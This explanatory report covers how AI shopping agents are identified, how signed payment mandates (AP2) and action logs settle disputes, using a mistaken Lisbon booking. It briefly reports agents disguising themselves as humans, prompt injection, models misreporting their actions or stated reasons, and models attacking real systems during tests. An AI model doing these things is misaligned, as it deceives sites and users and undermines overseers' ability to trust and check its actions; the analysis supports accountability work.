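Automated programs account for more than half of the traffic to the sites Cloudflare serves, and AI agents are growing fastest, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026). Rijo's *Explaining verified bot* (2026) puts automated programs at 57.4% of requests for web pages. These totals also include search crawlers and scrapers, so they don't show how many shopping agents there are. In its November paper, Cloudflare predicted that agent traffic may overtake human browsing but gave no current figure for agent traffic.

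Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that most did not disclose by default that they were AI, and that some were designed to get past anti-bot defenses and imitate human browsing. The index describes products as they were in 2025, before Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots came out.

Since then, some large providers have begun to sign, though often only in part:

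| Provider | Practice in 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT's agent signs its requests |
| Google | Signs some requests from its agents and calls this experimental |
| Amazon | Its AgentCore service, which other companies use to run agents, signs with a single key and plans separate keys for customers |
| Meta | Began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October |

Meta did not announce that its Muse agent had started signing requests. DataDome, a bot detection company, found the signatures on only a few requests, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026). Amazon uses a single key for the agents on its service, so a hotel can see that an agent runs on that service but not which company built it.

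Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains how sites can admit its signed agents. In a passage quoted by Search Engine Journal, Google also tells sites to keep checking network addresses and user-agent strings while it expands signing. For now, requiring signatures would shut out some genuine Google agents, but accepting the older signals alone would let in some fakes.

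### Who decides which agents get in

Signatures may also give a few large companies control over who can run an agent. The website Agent Community makes this objection to Cloudflare, whose customers can admit "verified bots" and "signed agents" as a group. To get on those lists, a provider has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and have enough traffic. Cloudflare removes providers whose traffic drops off. A new travel-booking agent with 50 users could sign every request correctly and still have too little traffic to qualify.

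Cloudflare has a reason to check agents because its signed-agent program covers software that takes orders from the public, and Lee notes in *The age of agents* that such agents blur the line between harmless and malicious bots. The protocol doesn't require Cloudflare's approval. Anyone can publish a key or a competing list of providers, and any site can check a key. But a small hotel is unlikely to do its own checking when its web host offers a switch marked "allow verified agents", so in practice the company that sets the default has much of the power the critics describe.

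Support from other large companies could add to this concern. *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, 2026) reports that Google, Shopify and several browser makers backed PACT, another Cloudflare protocol for establishing trust in agents, in June 2026. Cloudflare's newer coalition on agent identity plans to take its work to standards bodies but has not named its members. Registration with Visa or Mastercard raises the same concern, and a provider that fails to register may lose access to card payments as well as to websites.

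Merchants can also use identification against competitors. A retailer with its own shopping agent has a motive to turn away others. Amazon, which blocks other companies' agents, complained that Perplexity's Comet was disguised as a human user. Defenders of identification can reply that sites already block agents, usually more crudely. A site that can reliably identify agents can be selective about which ones it blocks and where. Cloudflare's customers, for example, can block some agents only on pages that carry ads.

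An agent that gives its real name is easier to block than one that imitates Chrome, so identifying it puts the provider at a disadvantage unless sites offer a benefit in return. Home Depot offers one by admitting agents that identify themselves and their customers. If more merchants banned agents altogether, as United Airlines has, providers would have good reason to stop signing their agents' requests.

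### Tracking

A signature made with the provider's key reveals little about any one user, because all the provider's users share that key. The draft advises against giving each person their own key, since every site could then recognize that person. Identifiers for instances and users create the same problem. If the agent gave the same user number to a hotel, a pharmacy and a dating site, the three could combine their records on that user.

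The provider can avoid this by calculating a different number for each site, using HMAC and a secret key *K*:

ID = HMAC(*K*, user ‖ site)

The hotel would see the same number each time the user came back and could block it after abuse. The pharmacy would see an unrelated number, and without *K* the two sites could not link the numbers. They could still match the user's name or email address if the agent gave it to both. The provider knows every site the user visits, so this protects users only from tracking by the websites.

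Cloudflare has proposed using anonymous credentials, which let a visitor prove that they hold a valid credential and haven't exceeded its usage limit, without revealing which credential it is. A site could then limit how many requests one person makes without recognizing them from one visit to the next.

Anonymity makes it harder to trace someone after a harmful action, but a site can ask for different proof at different stages. An anonymous credential would suit someone comparing hotel prices, who has no need to identify themselves. A sign-in would suit the booking, since the person will have to give a name and a card anyway.

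### Agents without a provider

Some people run agents on their own computers with software such as OpenClaw, and there may be no company that can sign for these agents. Cloudflare's November paper deals mainly with agents hosted elsewhere and treats locally run agents separately.

Even when a company provides the agent, it can't safely put its private key in software that people download, because anyone could extract the key and sign requests as that company. The company could sign each request on its own server instead, but it would then learn about everything the agent does, and some people run a local agent to avoid that.

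Web Bot Auth allows the user to publish a key on a personal website. In the draft's example, the agent of a user called Alice signs a request, and a remote browser adds its own signature when it forwards the request. The two signatures show that both took part, but do not prove that the agent authorized the browser to act. A personal domain also has no reputation with the hotel, and its key would identify Alice to every site her agent visits.

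For an ordinary purchase, such as a hotel booking, it may be enough for the user to vouch for the agent. The user signs in with a passkey, and the hotel gives the agent a token that specifies the dates and the price limit. The hotel then knows who the customer is and what they allowed, even if it doesn't recognize the software. But if the agent books the wrong week, the hotel and the customer will have no provider to ask for an explanation or a refund.

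## Signed purchase instructions and restricted payment credentials

A mandate is a signed, machine-readable record of what a user told an agent to buy, or of the purchase the user approved. The agent sends it with the payment, so the merchant and the payment companies can check it before any money moves and keep it in case of a dispute. A hotel that doesn't recognize an agent could still trust a booking that came with a mandate, because the mandate is proof of what the user wanted.

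Google introduced a protocol for such records, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. In April 2026, it released version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance. Google explained in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the donation was meant to keep AP2 independent of any one platform. A FIDO Alliance working group with chairs from Mastercard and Visa is using AP2 as a starting point for standards on purchases by agents.

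### Four mandates for one purchase

AP2 separates what the user is buying from how they pay. The checkout mandate goes to the merchant. The payment mandate goes to the credential provider (the wallet or other service that supplies the means of payment), the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network.

Both kinds can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase that the agent has yet to find, and a closed one covers a specific order. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the contents of each:

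| Mandate | What it contains | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Conditions on the purchase, such as allowed merchants and items, and the agent's public key | The user's side, in advance |
| Closed checkout | The merchant's signed order and a hash of it | The user's side if the user is present, otherwise the agent |
| Open payment | Limits on the amount, the payee and the means of payment, and the agent's public key | The user's side, in advance |
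| Closed payment | The exact amount, payee and means of payment, and the same hash | The user's side if the user is present, otherwise the agent |

The hash holds the two closed mandates together:

checkout_hash = transaction_id = H(order signed by the merchant)

If a thief attached the payment mandate for the $584 room to another order, the hashes would not match and the payment processor would have to refuse the payment. When the agent buys on its own, each closed mandate also contains a hash of the open mandate that authorizes it.

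The hotel doesn't need to see the payment mandate, so the mandate's $600 limit can stay hidden from it, unlike a price limit in an access token. The card network doesn't need to know which room the user is booking. In a dispute, the parties can use the shared hash to match the payment mandate to the booking details.

### Buying with the user present

Suppose the agent has picked the wrong week and the user is still at the screen. The purchase would go like this:

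1. The hotel's system signs an order for 21 to 24 May, non-refundable, at $584.
2. The agent drafts the two closed mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that no AI model controls. It could be part of a wallet, a banking app or the agent provider's own app.
3. The screen shows the order. The user approves it, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface has both mandates signed.
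4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The hotel compares the checkout mandate with the order it signed, then submits the token.
6. The payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this order. The hotel and the processor each return a signed receipt.

The user can spot the wrong week at the third step. If they miss it, their signature is good evidence that they approved that week. AP2 doesn't specify the order's format, so the hotel's order might leave out the cancellation terms, and then the signature wouldn't cover them.

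AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the core specification, acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout could often replace this procedure, because the user sees and approves the final order anyway. Mandates are more useful when the user is no longer present to approve the order.

### Buying after the user has left

To book a hotel room while the user is absent, the agent first states its interpretation of the request. The user approves this and signs open mandates, which contain the conditions for the booking. Later, the agent finds a room, gets a signed order from the hotel and signs closed mandates for that order with its own key. The hotel and the credential provider receive both the open and closed mandates, and ordinary software, not an AI model, checks that the order meets the conditions.

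The open mandate includes the agent's public key, so another agent can't use a stolen copy. A merchant that isn't sure it can meet the user's needs can require the user to come back and confirm.

AP2 allows the "user's signature" to be made with either the user's own key or the agent provider's key. In the first arrangement, the user holds a credential from an issuer that the merchant trusts, and their wallet signs with the matching key. In the second, the agent provider shows the user the terms and then signs with its own key. The second is simpler to set up, but if the user later says that the provider's agent made a mistake, the main evidence of the user's consent will be a signature made by the provider.

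### The Lisbon mandate, written twice

Here is a simplified open payment mandate with only a price limit. It leaves out the hash that ties it to the open checkout mandate, and the amount is in cents:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "USD", "max": 60000 }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "travel-agent-public-key" },
  "exp": 1803913200
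}
```

The second version keeps this payment mandate and adds conditions to the open checkout mandate:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.checkout.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "com.example.hotel_stay",
      "city": "Lisbon",
      "arrival": "2027-05-14",
      "departure": "2027-05-17",
      "refundable": true }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": "travel-agent-public-key" },
  "exp": 1803913200
}
```

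The agent now presents its order for 21 to 24 May:

| Check | Who makes it | Price limit only | With dates and refundability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures and hashes are valid | Hotel and credential provider | Passes | Passes |
| $584 is within $600 | Credential provider | Passes | Passes |
| The room is in Lisbon | Hotel | No such check | Passes |
| Arrival is on 14 May | Hotel | No such check | **Fails** |
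| Departure is on 17 May | Hotel | No such check | **Fails** |
| The room is refundable | Hotel | No such check | **Fails** |
| Result | | The booking goes through | The hotel refuses it |

The type "com.example.hotel_stay" is invented, because AP2 has no standard condition for travel dates or refundability. Its two checkout conditions cover merchants and items. Its payment conditions cover amounts, payees and repeat purchases, among other things. The payment condition called "execution date" limits when the payment happens, not when the guest arrives.

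A hotel could work around this by giving every combination of room, dates and cancellation terms its own item number, so that the user could sign a list of acceptable numbers. That might suit someone who has already chosen a hotel, but someone who wants the agent to search hotels across Lisbon can't list the items beforehand.

AP2 lets anyone define a new condition, as long as they specify its fields and how to evaluate it. A hotel that doesn't understand a condition must treat it as failed, and the user may then have to approve the order in person. So the second mandate would stop the wrong booking even at a hotel that didn't recognize "com.example.hotel_stay". But that hotel would also reject a correct booking until the user returned, which defeats the purpose of delegating the booking to an agent.

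The hotel could ignore the dates and take the money anyway, just as it could with an access token. With a signed mandate, however, the agent's files would still contain the user's signed conditions, the hotel's signed order and its receipt. Anyone who later repeated the check would see that the hotel had accepted an order for 21 May under a mandate for 14 May.

### Payment tokens tied to an agent, merchant or amount

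A mandate records why a payment should go through. To make the payment, the merchant submits a payment token as it would a card number. The card network looks up the real card, checks any restrictions on the token and asks the card issuer to approve the payment.

Restrictions limit what a thief or a misbehaving agent can do with a token. Another agent can't spend a token that works only for the user's travel agent, and a fake booking site can't charge one that works only at the hotel. But a token limited by agent, merchant and amount would still allow the Lisbon mistake, in which the right agent pays a genuine hotel an acceptable amount.

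A token can also be tied to a particular order. AP2 requires the merchant's payment processor to check this link, and suggests putting the closed payment mandate inside the token. The ChainIT system that Blackburn and colleagues describe ties its single-use credential to a hash of details such as the payee, amount, currency and fees. The hash would also have to cover the dates of the stay to catch a switch to another week at the same price.

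### Verifiable Intent and the Agentic Commerce Protocol

Mastercard developed a related framework, Verifiable Intent, with Google and announced it as an open-source standard in March 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Google and Mastercard contribute agentic commerce standards to FIDO Alliance* (2026). Like AP2, it has been contributed to the FIDO Alliance. The alliance's chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, describes the two as complementary. AP2 standardizes how the parties define and communicate the user's consent, and Verifiable Intent standardizes how they prove it.

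A Verifiable Intent credential links the user to a cryptographic key, often stored on the user's device, and contains the limits the user set. Each party gets only the part it needs. Kaushik stresses that card issuers, networks and merchants can check the credential themselves without relying on a company's private logs. That would help a user in a dispute with the agent provider, since the evidence wouldn't all come from the provider. Verifiable Intent also works with protocols other than AP2.

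The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe released in September 2025, connects a chatbot directly to a merchant's checkout. The agent pays with what Stripe calls a shared payment token, which lets the merchant charge the user's saved card without seeing the card details. The token limits which seller can charge the card, how much and until when. *Protocol Deep Dive* (2026), an unsigned technical comparison, contrasts this design with AP2, which tries to record what the user authorized and under what conditions.

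For the Lisbon booking, a shared payment token capped at $600 would work like the mandate that sets only a price limit. The hotel would have proof that it could charge the card, but no statement from the user about which week to book.

### From Instant Checkout to ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI built the Agentic Commerce Protocol for Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT. Merchants paid OpenAI a fee on each purchase, which the company described as small, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* reports that the feature worked with only a limited set of merchants and struggled to gain traction. OpenAI soon moved away from it and by March 2026 had introduced a redesigned way to find and compare products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

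With ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, the agent fills in the merchant's existing checkout page. Merchants don't have to build anything for it, but they do have to make sure their firewalls don't block the agent's signed requests.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the user adds a card once, then reviews the items, total and card before each purchase and approves it with a security check such as a fingerprint scan. The approval creates a record of the purchase the user authorized. The card network then supplies a payment token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, which the agent uses to pay.

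For now, US Pro subscribers must be adults to use ChatGPT Wallet and can pay only through dots. The Wallet accepts US credit cards but not debit or virtual cards, according to a Korean summary of OpenAI's help pages, *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026). The merchant remains the seller and handles cancellations and refunds, while the card issuer handles disputes.

Because the user approves every order, the Wallet resembles AP2's procedure for purchases made with the user present. But a merchant that uses its ordinary checkout page doesn't sign the order first, so the evidence depends more on what OpenAI showed the user and saved. The user reviews "items", which for a hotel room could mean just "double room, 3 nights" or could include the full dates and cancellation terms.

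OpenAI says that users keep their card's protections for eligible disputes, such as those over defective items. These protections may not apply if an agent books a non-refundable hotel room for the wrong week, because the room isn't defective and the hotel would have supplied exactly what the agent ordered.

OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents buy within set spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). Permission to spend up to $600 on a hotel this week would meet all three limits and still allow the mistaken booking. The missing conditions on dates and refundability would matter more under this arrangement, because nobody would review the order.

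### Replayed mandates and manipulated orders

A valid mandate is dangerous if someone can use it twice. Suppose the hotel's server stops responding after the agent sends its order, and the agent sends it again. If the hotel and the payment companies process both copies, the user pays $1,168 for two rooms. Signature checks would not prevent this, because the signatures on both copies are genuine.

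*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (February 2026), written before AP2 version 0.2, found that AP2 gave mandates an expiry time but didn't require anyone to reject a mandate they had already accepted. The protocol also didn't strictly require a check at the time of payment that the money was going to the intended merchant, which matters when many merchants share a payment processor.

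Version 0.2 of AP2 added defenses. An agent must now wait for a signed rejection before it uses the same open mandate for another order, and the payment mandate names the payee. The documentation also recommends having ordinary software, rather than the model, control the agent's signing key. But the agent's side is responsible for waiting, and AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker. Credential providers and card networks are allowed, but not required, to refuse overlapping mandates. A credential provider that refuses them would be the best safeguard against two bookings at different hotels.

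Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, analyzed version 0.2 and listed 48 threats, eight of which they rated high. They scored each one from 0 to 10:

score = (technical severity + agent-related risk) ÷ 2 × 0.97

The agent-related part covers factors such as autonomy, memory and unpredictability. The figure is 0.97 because the attacks had worked in demonstrations but had not appeared in real use.

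| Threat | Technical severity | Agent-related risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating what the agent reads before anyone signs | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 (high) |
| Replaying a mandate, with a single agent | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 (medium) |
| Replaying a mandate, with several agents | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 (medium) |

The gap between these scores is small and depends on the researchers' judgments, and the scores assume no added defenses. The order still makes sense, because software can reject a mandate it has seen before but has no simple way to tell that a hotel's page misled the agent. An attacker who gets "21 May" into the draft mandate doesn't need a stolen key, because the user's side will sign it.

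AP2's documentation assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and relies on the signed conditions to limit the damage. If the only condition is a $600 limit, the agent could at worst spend $600 on a room the user can't use.

Aviv and colleagues also point to a problem with marketplaces, which would include many hotel booking sites. The user may sign a mandate that names the booking site, while another company sets the price and supplies the room. The signed record might then omit that company, even though it has the relevant facts.

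Aviv and colleagues had to build their own test system because they could find no complete public deployment of AP2. The protocol's code samples use mock payment providers. The August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) lets merchants announce that they accept AP2 mandates, but claims about how mandates perform in real disputes remain largely untested.

### What a signature proves about intent

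AP2's documentation presents mandates as a way to help settle disputes. A card network could compare the order that the user signed with what the customer and the merchant now say. This should work well against a merchant that changes the price or delivers something else. An agent's mistake is harder, as the possible explanations for the Lisbon booking show:

| What happened | What the signed records would show |
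|---|---|
| The user asked for the wrong week | A mandate for 21 to 24 May and an order that matches it |
| The agent wrote the wrong week into the mandate, and the user signed it | A mandate for 21 to 24 May and an order that matches it |
| The user signed only a price limit, and the agent chose the wrong week | An order within the limit |
| The user signed for 14 to 17 May, and the agent ordered 21 to 24 May | An order that breaks the mandate, which the hotel should have refused |
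| A thief unlocked the user's wallet | A valid mandate and a matching order |

The records give a clear answer only when a booking breaks the signed dates. They don't show whether the user asked for the wrong week or the agent wrote the request down incorrectly.

Aashis Luitel gives a starker example in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer, agent provider and payment service may all have accurate records, yet nothing in those records connects the charge to the instruction. A retailer that required a mandate would have stopped this purchase, because the user had never signed one. Luitel goes further and proposes that the agent provider keep the original request, translate it into limits that other systems can enforce, and have the user approve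 the translation. An investigator could then compare the user's words with the mandate.

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of the company Integria AI, raises a broader objection in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026). Wagman considers signed mandates necessary, but argues that they can't prove that the agent understood the user's preferences, acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives. In Wagman's hypothetical example, an agent booking a family vacation on a $5,000 budget chooses non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts an offer from the airline's agent that drops the checked bags. The user authorized every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

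A defender of AP2 could reply that part of this example describes a badly written mandate. Software could check the dates, checked bags and refund terms if someone defined the conditions, and Wagman wants mandates to include rules such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". The defender could add that AP2 offers only supporting evidence and leaves decisions about liability to the payment networks.

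These are good replies for terms the user has stated, but they help less with preferences that the user never thought to mention or that are hard to express in a form software can check. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. A mandate could list acceptable seats, but someone has to decide which seats count as close, and if the agent drafts the list, the user is again relying on its judgment.

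The replies also don't address the point about loyalty. Suppose two refundable rooms in Lisbon are equally good and available from 14 to 17 May, one at $510 and the other at $584, and the more expensive hotel pays the agent's provider a commission. If the agent books the $584 room, the order meets every condition in the detailed mandate and all the signatures are valid, but the user has paid $74 more than necessary. To discover that, someone would need to know which other rooms the agent saw and why it didn't choose them.

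## Action logs and what they can prove

To find out why the agent passed over the $510 room, an investigator would need a record of the search results the agent received, which an action log can include.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the companies that run agents and the websites that agents use keep logs of agents' inputs and outputs. After an incident, an investigator could use these logs to trace the harm to its source, which may be a choice the user made. A log could be a short summary or a complete record, with separate categories for tool use, internal reasoning and memory. More detailed logs are more useful, but they cost more to keep and analyze, and they reveal more about the user.

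Software can log an AI agent's actions automatically. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that this makes AI agents' actions in some ways easier to follow than human agents' actions, but that outsiders can still see little of what AI agents do.

### The log of the Lisbon booking

A log detailed enough to settle a dispute about the Lisbon room might have nine entries. The details here are invented.

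| Entry | Time (UTC) | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13:50:02 | Instruction | "Book a refundable room in Lisbon, 14 to 17 May, at most $600" |
| 2 | 13:50:03 | Permission in force | May use hotel.example and the saved card, up to $600; must ask before paying |
| 3 | 13:50:03 | Agent | travel-agent-17, software version 4.2, model version of 10 February 2027 |
| 4 | 13:56:40 | Page as shown | Image and text of the hotel's calendar for May 2027 |
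| 5 | 13:56:42 | Action | Clicked the days labeled "21" and "24" |
| 6 | 13:56:45 | Page as shown | Order summary: "21 to 24 May, non-refundable, $584" |
| 7 | 13:58:10 | Approval | Prompt: "Book this hotel for $584?" User chose "Yes" |
| 8 | 14:00:00 | Action | Clicked "Book" |
| 9 | 14:00:03 | Result | Confirmation number; 21 to 24 May, non-refundable, $584 |

Entry 7 includes the wording of the prompt, which matters as much as the user's answer. The prompt left out the dates, so the provider could not fairly argue that the user had approved the wrong week.

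Entry 2 records the permission in force at the time of the booking because the user may have granted it long before. Luitel notes in Fortune that an access token approved weeks earlier can still allow a purchase today, even if today's instruction is only to search. The log therefore needs to record both the instruction and the permission.

If the travel agent had passed the job to a sub-agent, entry 3 would also have to show who delegated what to whom. The "act" field of an access token can supply some of this information. Ibrahim and Li list a faithful record of such authorization events among their requirements for agent systems. They reason that nobody can prevent all misuse when agents find new tools and partners as they work, so people must be able to detect and trace it afterwards.

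### Telling a misread date from a wrong page

Signed mandates could not show whether the user had asked for the wrong week or the agent had misread the request. The log can, and it can also separate the agent's mistakes from the hotel's:

| What went wrong | Request (entry 1) | First click (entry 5) | Order summary (entry 6) | Confirmation (entry 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asked for the wrong week | 21 to 24 May | "21" | 21 to 24 May | 21 to 24 May |
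| The agent misread the request or the calendar | 14 to 17 May | "21" | 21 to 24 May | 21 to 24 May |
| The calendar jumped to the next free dates and the agent didn't notice | 14 to 17 May | "14" | 21 to 24 May | 21 to 24 May |
| The hotel's page displayed the wrong dates | 14 to 17 May | "14" | 14 to 17 May | 21 to 24 May |

In the last row, the hotel displayed one week but took an order for another, so the date mistake is the hotel's. The agent's provider would still have to explain why the agent accepted a room marked "non-refundable".

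A less detailed log might record only where on the screen the agent clicked. In May 2027 the 14th and the 21st are both Fridays, so a typical calendar shows the 21st directly below the 14th. Without an image of the page, nobody could tell whether the agent had clicked one row too low or the hotel had laid out the calendar badly.

The log should also keep the page in the form the agent received it. Some agents work from screenshots, while others read the page's underlying text. A prompt injection in invisible text would not appear in a screenshot, so if the log contained only images, a manipulated agent's action could look like an ordinary error.

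### Hash chains

The provider writes the log and may be to blame for the booking, so the user needs some assurance that it hasn't edited the entries. A hash chain makes later edits detectable. The logging software computes a hash for each entry that also covers the hash before it:

*h*(*i*) = H(*h*(*i* − 1), entry *i*)

Here *h*(0) is a fixed starting value. The hash for entry 5 depends on entries 1 to 5, and the hash for entry 9 depends on the whole log.

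Suppose someone at the provider changes entry 5 from "21" to "14", which would shift the blame to the hotel's calendar. The edit changes *h*(5), which is used to calculate *h*(6), so *h*(6) changes too, and so on up to *h*(9).

The hash chain helps only if someone outside the provider has a copy of the original final hash, *h*(9). Otherwise the provider could edit entry 5, quickly recompute the last five hashes and present a valid chain. The agent could include *h*(9), a string of 64 characters, in the user's confirmation email or in the order it sends to the hotel. Anyone with that string could later recompute the chain from the log and check whether the final hash matched. This check would also reveal whether the provider had cut off the last entries, since a shorter chain would end in a different hash.

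### One entry in a million

A provider with many customers might log a million entries an hour. If it put them all into one hash chain, checking an early entry against the final hash would require every later entry, including other people's bookings.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. With four entries *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

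root = H( H(H(*a*), H(*b*)), H(H(*c*), H(*d*)) )

The provider can prove that *c* is in the log without showing the user *a*, *b* or *d*. It hands over *c* and two hashes, H(*d*) and H(H(*a*), H(*b*)). The user hashes *c*, combines the result with H(*d*), combines that with the other hash and checks that the final hash equals the root.

Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for one entry among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

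The provider has to publish the root where everyone sees the same one. If it sent roots privately, it could keep two versions of the log and send the user the root of one and the card issuer the root of the other. After publishing a root, the provider can't add or change an entry in that hour's log without producing a different root.

### False and missing entries

Neither method shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the log recorded a click on "14" when the agent had clicked "21", the chain would preserve the false entry.

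A log that a model writes about its own actions is weak evidence. Operator reported $19.68 for eggs that cost $31.43, and Qwen3-30B described actions it had never taken. It is better for the browser to record the click and the page directly. But the provider usually controls the browser as well, and a bug or a dishonest employee could still put false entries in the log.

A chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the software never logged the approval prompt, the entries on either side would link up as if there had been no prompt. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because an unrecorded event never gets a number.

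The best check on both problems is a second log kept by someone else. The hotel's server records the requests it receives, so a request that appears in its log but not in the provider's suggests an omission. If the agent signed the request, the hotel can also prove that it did not invent it. Chan and colleagues expect the provider's log to show how a website affected the agent's overall behavior, and the website's log to show more about what happened on the site itself.

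### What the agent gives as its reason

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, and a log can include it. For example, the entry before a click might read "The user wants 14 to 17 May. I will select 21 May, the nearest available date." That entry is a useful clue to why the agent chose 21 May, but the stated reason may not be what caused the choice. In the *CAVEAT* tests, GPT-5.6 Sol followed whichever preference the user had mentioned first and then described it as the user's priority.

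Changing one detail and running the agent again is a better way to test an explanation for its action. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examwas four cases in which the company's models had broken into other organizations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

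A belief that the targets weren't real can't fully explain why the models attacked. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that Claude Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and attacked anyway.

An investigator could test the $584 room in the same way, by giving the agent the logged search results again without mentioning the commission. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the investigator would need many runs with the commission and many without it. If the agent chose the $584 room in 80 of 100 runs with the commission and 10 of 100 without it, the commission would almost certainly have affected the choice, whatever the agent wrote at the time. The test requires the exact model version from entry 3, which the provider may have withdrawn by then.

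### Who has the records, and for how long

Four parties are likely to have some record of the Lisbon booking.

| Holder | Likely record | How the user could get it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | All nine entries, if it logs in full | From the product's history, or by request | It may be at fault, and it decides what to keep |
| Hotel | Requests to its server, the order, the confirmation | By asking the hotel | It may not keep a copy of the page as it looked that day |
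| Card issuer | Amount, merchant, time and payment token | From a statement or in a dispute | Nothing about dates or cancellation terms |
| User | The chat, the confirmation email, any screenshots | Already has it | Little or nothing about pages the agent saw in a remote browser |

In the European Union, data protection law lets people ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, and the company normally has a month to answer. A log of someone's hotel search would usually count as personal data. The United States has no general federal law of this kind, though some states give residents similar rights.

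Combining these records is hard because each company labels the same event differently. Luitel encountered this problem in doctoral research that used data breach records to follow organizations over several years. Whenever an organization's identifier changed, its history split into separate pieces. The record of an agent's purchase can split in the same way if the provider identifies it by a session number, the hotel by a confirmation number and the bank by a payment reference. A mandate's shared hash could link these records, but only where the merchant and the payment companies support mandates.

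A user also can't obtain a log that the provider has deleted. According to Chan and colleagues, some cloud companies offered business customers language models with no lasting logs in 2024, and Google's version kept logs for 72 hours.

Suppose the agent books on 1 March 2027 and the user discovers the mistake at the hotel desk 74 days later, on 14 May. A log with a 72-hour retention limit would have expired on 4 March, and one with a 30-day limit on 31 March.

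Chan and colleagues argue that some logs should be kept after the agent stops running, because harm can appear late and because a user may start a new agent with the old one's memory. If the user had a second agent plan day trips from the first agent's notes, the wrong week would carry over, and an investigator would need both agents' logs to find where the error began.

People who run an agent on their own computer keep the log themselves and could edit it before a dispute. They would also benefit from sending the final hash to the hotel on the day of the booking.

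### Logging duties in law

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must make it possible to identify risks and major changes and to monitor how the system operates. Other articles require companies that provide or use such a system to keep any logs they control for at least six months. If the log of the Lisbon booking were kept for only six months, it would last until September.

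These duties have not started. An EU amendment in force by the end of July 2026 moved the start date for uses listed in the act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices and toys, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.

Shopping agents probably won't fall under Article 12 even then, because Annex III doesn't list buying goods or booking hotel rooms as high-risk uses. Euronews (2025) reported that high-risk uses include analyzing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications.

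If the insurance application with the wrong date of birth was for life or health cover, the insurer's AI system for assessing risk and setting the price would count as high-risk and would have to keep logs. The user's agent ordinarily would not, even though it typed the wrong date.

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, comes closer to covering shopping agents. The bill would generally require a "custodial user agent", one that a user has authorized in a documented, limited and revocable way, to keep real-time records of its actions for that user. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying delegation and keeping auditable records.

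Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require anyone to link those records to the ones held by the retailer and the payment service.

### The cost of recording screens

Entry 4 contains an image of a web page. If the user is signed in to the hotel's site, that image might show their name, home address and past stays. An agent that works in the user's own browser could accidentally capture an email or a medical appointment.

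A log with one screenshot per action would gain 600 images a year from hotel bookings alone, assuming 20 bookings a year and 30 actions per booking. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more of people's activities, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. One provider may handle all of those activities, which would make it easier for the company or a government to monitor users.

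Keeping only the last screenshot before each payment would cut the 600 images to 20. In the Lisbon case, that image would show that the agent had accepted an order for 21 to 24 May. It would not show the calendar, so a reviewer couldn't tell whether the agent had clicked the wrong day or the calendar had jumped. A provider could compromise by keeping every image for a few weeks, and after that only the images from bookings the user can't cancel.

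Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. To allow deletion, the provider can store images separately and log only their hashes. If the user has an image deleted, the chain stays intact, but the evidence in the image is lost.

A plain hash doesn't protect short pieces of data well enough. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so anyone could hash them all and find the match. Adding a long random number to the date before hashing, and deleting that number along with the date, prevents this.

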